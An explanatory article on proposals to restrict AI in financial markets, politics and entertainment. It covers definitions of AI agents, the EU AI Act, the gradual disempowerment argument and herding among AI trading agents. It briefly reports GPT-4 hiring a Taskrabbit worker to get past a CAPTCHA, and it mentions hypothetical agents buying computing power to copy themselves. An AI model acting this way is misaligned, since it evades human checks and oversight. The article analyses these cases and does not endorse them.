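# Keeping AI out of markets, politics and mass entertainment: the arguments, and why restrictions are hard to enforce

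## What would it mean to keep AI out of markets, politics or entertainment?

Proposals to keep artificial intelligence (AI) out of financial markets, politics or mass entertainment concern where people may use AI systems. How capable the systems may become is the subject of a separate debate about pausing or slowing development. Supporters of these proposals otherwise have little in common. Some are AI researchers who fear that people will lose control of the economy and the state once machines run them. Others are actors and musicians who want to protect their livelihoods, or legislators alarmed by forged recordings of candidates. Their demands range from a total ban to a small label in the corner of a video.

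An exclusion is a rule that keeps AI systems out of a domain, or out of a specified role in it. More often, rules allow the systems in and govern how they must behave there. In this debate, politics includes government as well as elections, and markets include lending as well as trading. Most of the recent argument concerns large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. Companies now connect these models to other software so that they can take actions as well as write.

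### Tools and agents

A screenwriter who asks a chatbot for ten possible titles is using a tool, because she decides whether to use any of them. An AI agent, by contrast, takes actions, such as placing an order or logging in to an account, without a person directing each step. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for such systems, sets a stricter test with four conditions. An LLM must control the system, and the system must keep a record of its state between sessions, plan several steps towards a user's goal, and carry them out through outside software with some freedom to act without approval of each step. This excludes chatbots, which keep no such record and operate no outside software, and traditional automation, which contains no AI.

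In practice, systems fall along a range between the two. *ASTELD* borrows a five-level scale that starts with systems needing an instruction for every action and ends with systems under no human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes another that runs from "AI as a tool" to "AI as an agent", with the caveat that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, which is awkward for anyone drafting a rule, because a developer can ship the same model with or without a button that the user must press to approve each action.

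Most proposals for markets and government target AI agents, because of what agents could do if, for example, they had money to spend. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the blog of Bank of England staff, lists several possibilities: an AI system could hire people for tasks it cannot manage, buy computing power to copy itself, or advertise to change public opinion of AI. GPT-4 had already hired someone in 2023, using Taskrabbit to find a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have since announced plans to build payments into the work of AI agents. An essay in Fortune (2024) raises a broader concern, arguing that AI could upset the norms and institutions that let people in human economies depend on strangers, because what companies are building can no longer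 be described as a tool.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes AI systems by their autonomy, generality (how wide a range of tasks they can handle) and intelligence. He wants governments to stop companies from building systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people. A system strong in only one or two can still be what he calls "Tool AI", which he wants more of. Other proposals would restrict how AI is used. *Interventions for Maintaining Human Oversight* collects some that respond to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces their participation step by step. They include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular domains, and limits on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets.

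Not everyone accepts that agents are a new kind of thing. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes AI as "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and as a tool that people can and should control without drastic intervention. On this view, regulators should deal with dangerous uses as they appear, much as they introduced new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge to which automated trading probably contributed.

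The focus on agents also fits entertainment and campaign advertising rather badly, because the objection there is to what the machine made, and it matters much less who or what made the decisions along the way. A fake recording of a candidate does damage whether it was made by an agent or by a person using a voice-cloning tool. A session singer who loses work to generated vocals has no reason to care how many instructions the producer typed.

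### Five degrees of restriction

Restrictions come in at least five strengths. One rule of each kind, for each domain, might run as follows.

| Kind of rule | Markets | Politics | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on any use | An exchange accepts only orders that people worked out and entered unaided | A campaign may not use AI even to draft a leaflet | A festival refuses any film in which AI played a part, down to cleaning up the sound |
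| Ban on certain roles | AI may do research but may not place orders or own assets | AI may advise a minister but may not hold office | AI may do visual effects but may not play a speaking part |
| Human approval rule | A trader confirms each order before it goes out | An official signs each benefits decision that AI drafts | An editor clears each AI-written script before filming |
| Disclosure rule | A broker tells customers that AI chose the investment | An AI-made campaign advertisement carries a label | An AI-made song carries a label |
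| Liability after harm | A firm pays for the losses its trading agent causes | A candidate sues the maker of a deepfake, a realistic AI-made fake of a real person | A singer sues over a clone of her voice |

Only the first two rows describe full exclusions. A human approval rule, often called keeping a human in the loop, is a partial exclusion because it keeps AI from making the final decision, but only if the person reads what they approve. Disclosure and liability rules do not exclude AI.

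Milder rules are not always easier to enforce. Enforcing a total ban requires someone to find out whether AI was used at all, and a music service that wants to refuse AI-generated songs must first be able to recognise them. Disclosure rules have the same problem, including the labelling laws that some US states have passed for election deepfakes, because people with something to hide are the most likely to leave off the label. Liability applies after harm occurs, so nobody has to search for AI use beforehand, but a victim still has to trace the harm to someone who can pay. To make that easier for the more dangerous systems, Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which developers pay whether or not they were careless, for systems that combine his three properties. Makers of more limited systems would be protected from that liability.

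### How much is already there

All five kinds of rule would apply to domains where automated systems have been used for years. In algorithmic trading, for example, a computer program sets details of an order such as its timing, price or size. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, issued a briefing on the practice in February 2026. The text, in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), describes professional trading without algorithms as now the exception.

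Algorithms' share of trading is hard to measure. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* cites 2022 estimates by JP Morgan and Bloomberg that algorithms accounted for roughly 60–73% of trading volume in US shares, 40–50% in European shares and more than 70% in futures. Crisil Coalition Greenwich, a research firm that surveys trading desks, reports a lower figure, about 35% of volume, but it asked only "buy side" traders, who work at investment funds and similar institutions. For high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* gives just over half of US share volume and 24–43% of Europe's. The European range appears to be old, since it is identical to the one in an ESMA study, summarised in CMS's *ESMA* (2014), that used a sample of 100 stocks from May 2013.

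These figures count all algorithms, including ones that follow a handful of fixed rules, so they don't measure the use of AI. They show that machines set the terms of a great many trades, perhaps most trades in the United States, but not how many of those machines learn anything.

The same ambiguity affects the other domains, where it is even harder to say what share of activity uses AI. Lenders have used statistical models to score loan applicants for decades. Political campaigns in the United States similarly score voters by how likely each is to turn out or change sides, and send canvassers accordingly. People disagree about whether this is AI. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, including criminal risk and insurance risk. In most cases the method was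 decades old, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables, and none used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Entertainment is the clearest case of the three, because machine learning powers the recommender systems that select what social media users see next. Even there, the rest of the system, including handwritten business logic, can come to around a million lines of code, according to the essay.

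### What a definition catches

Suppose a legislature wants to keep LLM agents off the stock exchange, so it bans AI systems from placing orders. Two sellers arrive on the same morning.

The first is a pension fund with 500,000 shares to sell, which it would like to do without pushing the price down. Its broker uses an execution algorithm that aims for the day's volume-weighted average price,

$$\text{VWAP} = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i q_i},$$

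where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the price and size of each trade in that share during the day. The algorithm estimates from past days what fraction of trading falls in each half hour, and sells the same fraction of the fund's shares. If 8% of trading usually happens in the first half hour, it sells 40,000 shares then. Brokers have offered this service for a long time and hardly anyone objects to it.

The second seller is an LLM agent. It reads a company's results, concludes that the shares cost too much, decides how many to sell and sends its order. Each seller's order reaches the exchange as an instruction to sell 40,000 shares.

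The legislature now has to define an AI system. It might copy the definition in the EU's AI Act. According to *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a note on the ESMA briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, the Act covers machine-based systems with some degree of autonomy that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The agent clearly meets this definition. The execution algorithm arguably does too, since it infers a prediction about volume from past data and acts on it.

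A definition by function removes the doubt but covers more than this legislature wants. MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in financial instruments, applies the term "algorithmic trading" when a computer algorithm determines any individual parameter of an order, and on ESMA's reading merely slicing a large order into small ones is enough. The law also refers to "limited or no human intervention", but ESMA says a firm can't escape the definition by having a trader approve each order, because the program has still set the parameters. The briefing is non-binding (ESMA, 2026), but it shows how broadly a regulator has to read a definition to stop people from avoiding it.

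ESMA can use such a broad definition because the firms it covers face only testing, paperwork and controls that block faulty orders. A ban with the same wording would stop most professional trading.

The legislature might then try a narrower rule, perhaps using the four-part test from *ASTELD*. That would spare the pension fund, but an agent could avoid the rule by failing any one part of the test. Its owner can wipe its record between sessions, or add an approval button and click it every time. The owner can also split the task, so that the LLM picks the share and an ordinary execution algorithm, which contains no LLM, sends the orders. The simplest way to split the task is to have a person place the orders. Even under ESMA's broad reading, a program that only points a trader to an opportunity falls outside algorithmic trading, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. A trader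 who follows every tip without thinking has left the decision to the machine, but it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a trader is doing this or considering each tip.

ESMA warns in its briefing that, without a common understanding of the terms, firms may under-report their algorithmic systems, and that some may count many strategies as one while others claim to run thousands. These distortions arise under a rule that only requires testing, and a ban would give firms a much stronger reason to relabel their systems.

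A third option is to draw the line by degree, as Aguirre's three properties would. That does separate the two sellers, since the execution algorithm is autonomous but narrow, while the agent is autonomous and general. But it requires measuring autonomy, and *Defining AI Agents* points out that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability instead. Legislators also have little existing law to borrow from. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, there was still no clear legal definition of agentic AI at the end of 2025. Singapore's government framework offers a working definition, systems that plan across multiple steps to achieve set objectives "using AI agents", but this includes the word that most needs defining.

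### What the EU's AI Act does

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest law on AI so far, and it covers parts of all three domains. It sorts uses by risk and prohibits a few of them. High-risk uses are lawful if the provider meets strict conditions, including an assessment of the system before it goes on the market. A third group is subject to disclosure rules, and the rest carry no specific duties. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include judging people's creditworthiness and trying to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote.

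In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed the timetable. The current dates are below.

| Use | Treatment | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Judging people's creditworthiness | High-risk, lawful under conditions | 2 December 2027 |
| Influencing elections or votes | High-risk, lawful under conditions | 2 December 2027 |
| Algorithmic trading with AI | Not high-risk; disclosure if the system deals directly with people | 2 August 2026 |
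| Chatbots and deepfakes | Disclosure | 2 August 2026 |
| Generators of synthetic media | Marking of their output | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for those on the market before August |
| Realistic intimate images of a person without consent; child sexual abuse material | Prohibited | 2 December 2026 |

The high-risk rules for credit and elections were due to apply in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months. Its preamble cites late technical standards, late preparations by national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The delay also exempts more systems, because a credit-scoring system already on the market in December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

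The high-risk rules also have exceptions. The provider of a system on the high-risk list may conclude that it poses no significant risk. The provider then has to document that assessment and register the system, and an authority can check the assessment later. The election entry excludes tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign's logistics. This exclusion may well cover a program that tells canvassers which doors to knock on. Two years after the Act came into force, the European Commission has been drafting guidelines on what counts as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

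The EU AI Act's high-risk list does not include trading with AI, although the list is open to review every year. It has no entry for film, television or music either. They are mainly affected by the duty described in Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline*, under which providers must mark synthetic content and people must be able to identify deepfakes. The Act does not stop a studio from releasing a film with no human performers, or a fund from letting a model manage its whole portfolio.

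The last row of the table shows the only ban the Omnibus adds, which needed detailed limits and exemptions. For intimate images, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and excludes cartoons, medical uses and anything the person has agreed to. The limits on realism, identity and consent do not apply to child sexual abuse material, but the preamble exempts work that national law permits, such as criminal investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. A company that offers an image generator for general use breaks the rule only if either kind of material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards against it. The preamble defends the ban as a closely tailored interference with freedom of expression, and adds that providers may still develop the underlying ability to generate images, video and sound.

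## Why might people want humans to keep running all three?

The AI Act regulates AI one use at a time, and its duties don't depend on how much of the lending or campaigning is already done by machines. The most general argument for excluding AI is about that total, so it applies even if every AI system is safe, obedient and good at its job.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the fullest version. Slightly rearranged, their argument runs as follows.

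1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
3. AI could come to do nearly everything that these systems need people for, at lower cost.
4. Competition will push companies and governments to let it.
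5. The systems will then have less reason to serve people. Deliberate steering will weaken too, since a strike achieves nothing against an employer who can do without the strikers.
6. Failure in one system will spread to the others, and at some point people will no longer be able to reverse it.

The case for excluding AI depends mostly on the claim that markets, politics and entertainment serve people partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the extent to which a system gives people what they want, and they call the part that comes from the system's dependence on people "implicit". They think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If they are right, a law that reserves trading decisions, public office or speaking parts for humans would preserve a dependence that competition would otherwise end.

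### What the need for people protects

People depend on the economy for income, and the economy depends on their work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and for over a century around 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide it mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can pay because somebody wants her work. If AI does the work instead, workers stop getting paid, and businesses have less reason to make what they want.

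Earlier machines did not have this effect because they took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still decides what to add up, whereas AI may do both. The paper includes a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so a decade of rising pay would not be evidence that the danger had passed. Companies and workers might also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to acquire, which would make people easier to replace.

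"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, living on investments or state payments, while machines make a growing share of the decisions about what the economy produces. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some necessities become unaffordable. The milder outcome is enough to motivate keeping AI out of markets. The paper describes a possible future in which financial markets move too fast for people to take part in and are too complicated for them to regulate.

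The argument about culture is less familiar. Kulveit and colleagues treat songs, customs and beliefs as competing to spread, much as organisms do. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, and others by exploiting human weaknesses. Both kinds have needed people to carry them, which has limited the damage, because a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their community. If AI systems can write, select and pass on cultural material themselves, a harmful idea could survive without human followers. Machines could also test which variants hold an audience much faster than people can learn to resist them.

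The paper cites "Sydney" as an early sign. Sydney was a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these accounts ended up in the training data of later models. Unrelated models such as Llama 3.1 405B will now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. This is thin evidence for the larger claim, because people did most of the spreading, out of fascination with Sydney. The paper itself says that the harm was small.

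The picture of relative disempowerment in culture is more persuasive. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than their predecessors, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human film-making and music might similarly flourish in a niche while machines produced most of what people watched and heard.

States have needed people to pay taxes, serve in armies and obey the law day to day. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need gave governments a reason to educate their populations and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will turn up and obey. AI could supply the tax revenue, through the profits of automated companies, and do much of the policing and soldiering. A government with good enough surveillance might also stop protests before they began.

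All of this could happen while elections continue. Politicians might still formally make the decisions while asking AI what to pass, how to draft it and what the existing law says. Even on this account, such a state could work very well, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the story to mid-century, in what Sahoo presents as a speculative scenario. Governments spend their attention on visible emergencies, so they never make the slow loss of human influence a priority, and representatives end up ratifying what algorithms recommend.

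### How failure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can run in any direction, so we can't count on them to correct each other. A state can regulate its markets, but companies can also use their money to shape policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers could do the same, and they would have a strong motive to oppose any rule that made them stop.

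Fixing a problem in one of these areas can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it protects people from a failing labour market. But they then depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Letting the state protect culture from AI carries a similar risk, since officials would gain power over what people may see and say.

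The main reason for considering markets, politics and entertainment together is that power in one can weaken restrictions in another. For example, a ban on AI in elections would be hard to keep in place if the companies that wanted it repealed controlled most of the economy.

### The restrictions and their price

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response: measuring the loss of human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening that of people, and researching how to align whole societies. The limits on AI are the part that amounts to exclusion. They include human oversight of critical decisions and curbs on AI autonomy, asset ownership and market participation. Kulveit and colleagues also propose progressive taxes on revenue generated by AI, partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors, and cultural norms that discourage overly autonomous AI.

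These proposals take up only a few lines. They don't specify which decisions are critical, or whether an algorithm that sells shares for a pension fund counts as participating in a market. The paper doesn't propose banning AI-made films or music, or keeping AI out of politics altogether. Its ideas for strengthening human influence include AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with faster-moving opponents.

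*Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that restrictions would often sacrifice value, and that the more they sacrificed, the stronger the incentive to get around them would be. Countries that held back could also fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the states where people had the least influence. The paper therefore expects limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps", and says that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi accepts the diagnosis but is more pessimistic about the remedies, writing that "All known options seem horrible".

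Another difficulty with making people necessary by law is that the protection lasts only as long as the state is willing to enforce it. In the past, people were necessary without any such law because nothing could replace them. Now they would be relying on the state to preserve their power over it. That is a weaker position than they had before, though perhaps better than having no protection.

### Harari on a world made of words

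The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised a similar worry in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, but he based it on language (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He argued that humans came to dominate the planet because words let them persuade thousands of strangers to cooperate, whether in an army or a religion. AI can now put words in order better than many people can, and it will improve. He concluded that AI will take over anything made of words, including the legal system, books and religions based on books. Political leaders are also vulnerable, since they try to change the world by talking.

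His separate argument about finance was that AI systems might invent financial devices too complicated for any human to understand. People would then be like a horse that can see a few gold coins change hands when it is sold but has no idea what money is.

The claim that skill with words leads to control is doubtful. A law clerk may write better than the judge she works for, but the judge still decides the case, because a judge's authority comes from an appointment. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session, raised the related objection that people still watch the Olympics although machines and animals can outrun any athlete. Harari answered with a choice between a sympathetic human financial adviser and an AI that has no life story but gives better advice. His answer works well for investment, where the client mostly wants returns, but less well for courts and parliaments,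 where it matters who makes the decision as well as how good it is. Entertainment probably falls in between, since some listeners care who is singing and others just want background music.

Harari asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, able to hold property, file lawsuits and enjoy freedom of speech. Companies already have this status, as do some rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India, but people make their decisions, whereas an AI could make its own. Harari did not propose a ban, though his tone suggested that leaders should refuse, and he asked those who would refuse how they meant to stop it if the United States went ahead. Refusal alone would keep an AI from owning a company in its own name, but a bank could still let one trade on the bank's account, and a minister could still follow an AI's advice.

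### Dennett on counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called for a ban in a 2023 essay for The Atlantic. According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he wanted to outlaw creating or passing along "counterfeit people", meaning AI systems that can pass for real people online. He compared them to counterfeit money, which harms everyone who uses the currency because they can no longer trust the money they are handed.

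He argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Whoever controls convincing fake people can exploit voters' fears, distract them, and eventually talk them into policies that make them even easier to manipulate. Others will stop paying attention altogether. Even if people learn reliable ways to expose the fakes, having to check will make them trust one another much less. He also warns that these systems, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.

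Dennett also modelled his enforcement plan on banknotes, since most currencies carry a pattern, called the EURion constellation, that makes them hard to copy. He wanted AI developers to add a similar watermark, and makers of phones, computers and televisions to install software that would interrupt fakes with a warning. Anyone who disabled a watermark, or passed on technology without one, would face "horrific penalties", and companies would be liable for misuse of their products and of anything those products made. Aether Mug's *What's the Deal With Counterfeit People?* quotes him as saying that it would be reassuring to know that executives and technicians risked life in prison, on top of billions in restitution.

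Dennett's plan is narrower than his rhetoric. A watermark is only useful if someone is still making artificial people, so the plan looks like a disclosure rule with harsh penalties. It would apply to a bot that posed as a worried mother in an election campaign, or to an AI singer that a record label passed off as human. It would not cover a trading agent that sends orders to an exchange or a government system that openly refuses benefit claims, because neither pretends to be a person.

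The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions finds the argument unconvincing and suspects an ulterior motive, since fluent machines undercut a competitive advantage of well-educated people. That may be true of some critics of AI, but the bot in the election campaign would be just as deceptive. Some readers of Daily Nous raised a more philosophical objection. Dennett had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps predict what it does, so he seemed to have little ground for calling a sophisticated chatbot a fake. As another reader replied, whether a machine has beliefs is a separate question from whether it should be allowed to pose as a human.

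### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Dennett objects to deception, which most people already dislike, while Kulveit and colleagues rely on a claim about history. Their best evidence is the "rentier state", a government that lives on income such as oil revenue and barely needs to tax its citizens. Such governments can become more independent of the public, because people who pay no tax take less part in politics and the state can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

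Saudi Arabia and Oman fit the claim that a state which can do without its taxpayers may keep them comfortable while giving them little say. This relative disempowerment is bad, but less severe than destitution. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, goes further and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, since both have spent a good deal of oil money on public jobs and services for their citizens.

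Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built while a state depends on its people may outlast some of that dependence. But it isn't a clean test, because Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Governments also court pensioners, who mostly don't work and don't fight, because they vote. A defender of the argument can answer that pensioners live among millions of people whom the state does need, and benefit from rules written for everyone. Both sides are extrapolating, because no country has ever had a population that the state didn't need at all.

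People might also keep their influence by owning the machines. Shareholders already profit from companies whose workings they barely understand. Kulveit and colleagues offer the English landed aristocracy as a counterexample, since it owned most of the valuable property at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The argument also depends on institutions working reasonably well now. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 critique, points out that the framework needs enough alignment today to keep corrective feedback going, and that misjudging that alignment would undermine the policies based on it. If people have already lost much of their influence over financial regulation, for example, then reserving the existing jobs for humans would preserve an arrangement that doesn't serve the public very well.

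The loss of human influence must also be permanent to count as the catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how much influence people have at a given moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they lose it for good. People could have little influence and still have realistic ways to regain it. A society's dependence on AI does not by itself show that its people can no longer do so.

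Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios leave out opposition. As he reads them, feedback only ever makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without a serious fight, although people have often fought back in the past. He cites Alex Roland's *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. The criticism is fair, if slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they give reasons why resistance would be hard, but those reasons don't show that it would fail. Actors' unions and legislators who try to restrict AI are already putting up some of this resistance. Jedlička doesn't find the prospect comforting, because he expects the anticipation of advanced AI to provoke major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

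### Slow adoption and existing controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute presents AI as "normal technology", doubt that AI will displace people quickly or that competition will force people to give up control. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Although the figure is now two years old, they explain it by how slowly organisations change, which has less to do with the latest model. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line.

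They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do serious harm. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in detecting an infection the doctor hasn't yet noticed.

Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but it doesn't contradict an argument explicitly about gradual change. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, interprets remarks Narayanan made elsewhere to mean that AI will eventually make most of the decisions of a powerful chief executive like Tim Cook. If that reading is right, the two camps disagree more about timing than about how much AI will eventually do.

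They do disagree about what would be left for people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it, through audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic shutdowns. Market forces would drive much of this, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind.

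They nevertheless see little value in requiring a person to approve every action. They argue that this removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses to a less careful rival. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect competition to weaken this most obvious form of human control, but the two camps disagree about whether audits and monitoring can replace it.

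Social media fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument poorly, as they acknowledge. Competition from TikTok pushed other platforms towards feeds driven by recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. When a car crashes, everyone can see whose car it was, but researchers still disagree about what harm the feeds have done. A gradual loss of human influence would resemble the effects of the feeds much more than a car crash, so the controls that worked for cars may be weakest in culture and politics.

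Their optimism also depends partly on a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think AI will be much easier to control if it is not superhuman at persuasion. If the prediction about persuasion fails, they lose that reason for optimism. Even if it holds, they expect AI to worsen inequality, concentrate power and contribute to democratic backsliding. They consider these dangers serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

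### Where AI helps citizens

*Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) describes uses of AI that a broad exclusion from politics would give up. The engineer Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo with an AI avatar that answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream. He came fifth out of 56 candidates, and in 2025 he won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament. More than 150,000 Germans used Wahl.chat, a student project that answers questions about party platforms, in its first four months. In California, the news organisation CalMatters uses AI to search politicians' speeches, votes and donations for oddities, such as a changed vote that coincides with a large contribution, which reporters then investigate.

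Sanders and Schneier say that in all these cases AI helps people do democratic work that too few people are available to do. They don't claim that this outcome is inevitable. AI magnifies the aims of whoever uses it, including authoritarians, and German researchers found that election chatbots could be biased or invent facts. Sanders and Schneier would rather see governments develop "public AI" under democratic control than rely on large technology companies' products. They also accept some restrictions. *Rewiring Democracy*, a summary of their book on Schneier on Security, calls for resisting harmful deployments as well as regulating AI and using it responsibly.

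The line between assisting people and replacing them is appealing but may be hard to maintain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work drifts from the values that people working alone would have expressed, people can lose influence even while a person still holds every position.

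Brazil's courts, the fourth of Sanders and Schneier's examples, show both the benefits of AI and the pressure to keep using it. The courts use AI to sort cases, do legal research and prepare initial orders for signature, though judges still make the decisions. In 2025 the supreme court's backlog fell to its lowest level in 33 years. Sanders and Schneier credit AI with real gains in efficiency, but they don't compare these courts with similar ones that went without it. Lawyers have adopted AI too, and the number of new cases has grown by nearly 40% in five years. Sanders and Schneier partly welcome this growth, since suing the government is one way for citizens to hold it to account. But the growth also makes the courts' use of AI hard to reverse. If judges gave it up and lawyers did not, the backlog would probably start growing again, so a workable exclusion would have to cover both.

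## What could go wrong when AI agents trade?

Financial regulators have their own reasons to worry about AI agents, because a market can collapse in an afternoon, whereas gradual disempowerment would take years or decades. They fear that agents will all sell at once, learn to avoid competing with each other, stop trading when other people most need them to trade, or pursue goals that neither their owners nor the public want.

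Checking agents one at a time would miss much of what could go wrong. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the UK financial system, considered the matter in November 2026. It is concerned that harm could arise even when every agent does what its designers intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### Herding

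Suppose that 100 AI agents each manage a fund, and that on any given day each has a 5% chance of deciding to sell a certain share. If they decide independently, the chance that 20 or more sell on the same day is

$$P(X \ge 20) = \sum_{k=20}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{100-k} \approx 0.0000001,$$

or about one day in ten million. Now suppose that all 100 follow the same model and respond to it identically. On 95% of days nobody sells, and on the other 5% everybody does. The average is five sellers a day in both cases, so the danger doesn't show up in the average.

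Real markets would fall somewhere in between, and the same arithmetic covers two such cases.

| How the 100 agents decide | Average sellers per day | 20 or more sell | 50 or more sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | 5 | 1 day in 10 million | Practically never |
| 20 share a model, 80 decide independently | 5 | 1 day in 20 | Practically never |
| Ten models with ten agents each | 5 | 1 day in 12 | 1 day in 16,000 |
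| All share one model | 5 | 1 day in 20 | 1 day in 20 |

If just a fifth of the agents in a market run on the same model, 20 agents selling at once becomes a monthly event instead of an extremely rare one. Spreading the agents over ten models makes sales of that size slightly more frequent, because any two of the ten groups can sell at the same time, but it almost entirely prevents half the market from selling together. Whether that is good enough depends on how much selling the market can absorb.

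The first wave of sales can then cause another. Sellers use up the offers to buy at the current price, so the price drops, and agents with similar instructions may react to the drop in similar ways. Funds that bought with borrowed money may have to sell even if their agents would otherwise hold. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers.

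It isn't clear how similarly the agents would respond. Two funds can give the same model different data, clients and risk limits, and LLMs vary their answers even to identical questions. The Bank is running experiments with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, to find out which features of an agent's design produce herding. In one collaboration with the BIS, Project Logos, AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets, according to Business Quarter.

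An earlier experiment is partly reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve gave LLMs the kind of test economists have long used on people, in which each trader has a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models mostly relied on their own clue and followed the crowd less than people do. They did herd when they were instructed to maximise profit and copying others was the profitable choice. The experiment only tested copying, though, and agents that ignore each other can still all sell at once if they share a model and a source of news.

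People also herd for both reasons. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds following similar strategies in the government bond markets of several countries, often with borrowed money. Some of these funds cut their positions during the year, which apparently contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. The report doesn't attribute this to AI. The case against agents therefore has to be that they would make herding more common, larger or faster, and nobody has yet measured that in a real market.

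### Collusion without an agreement

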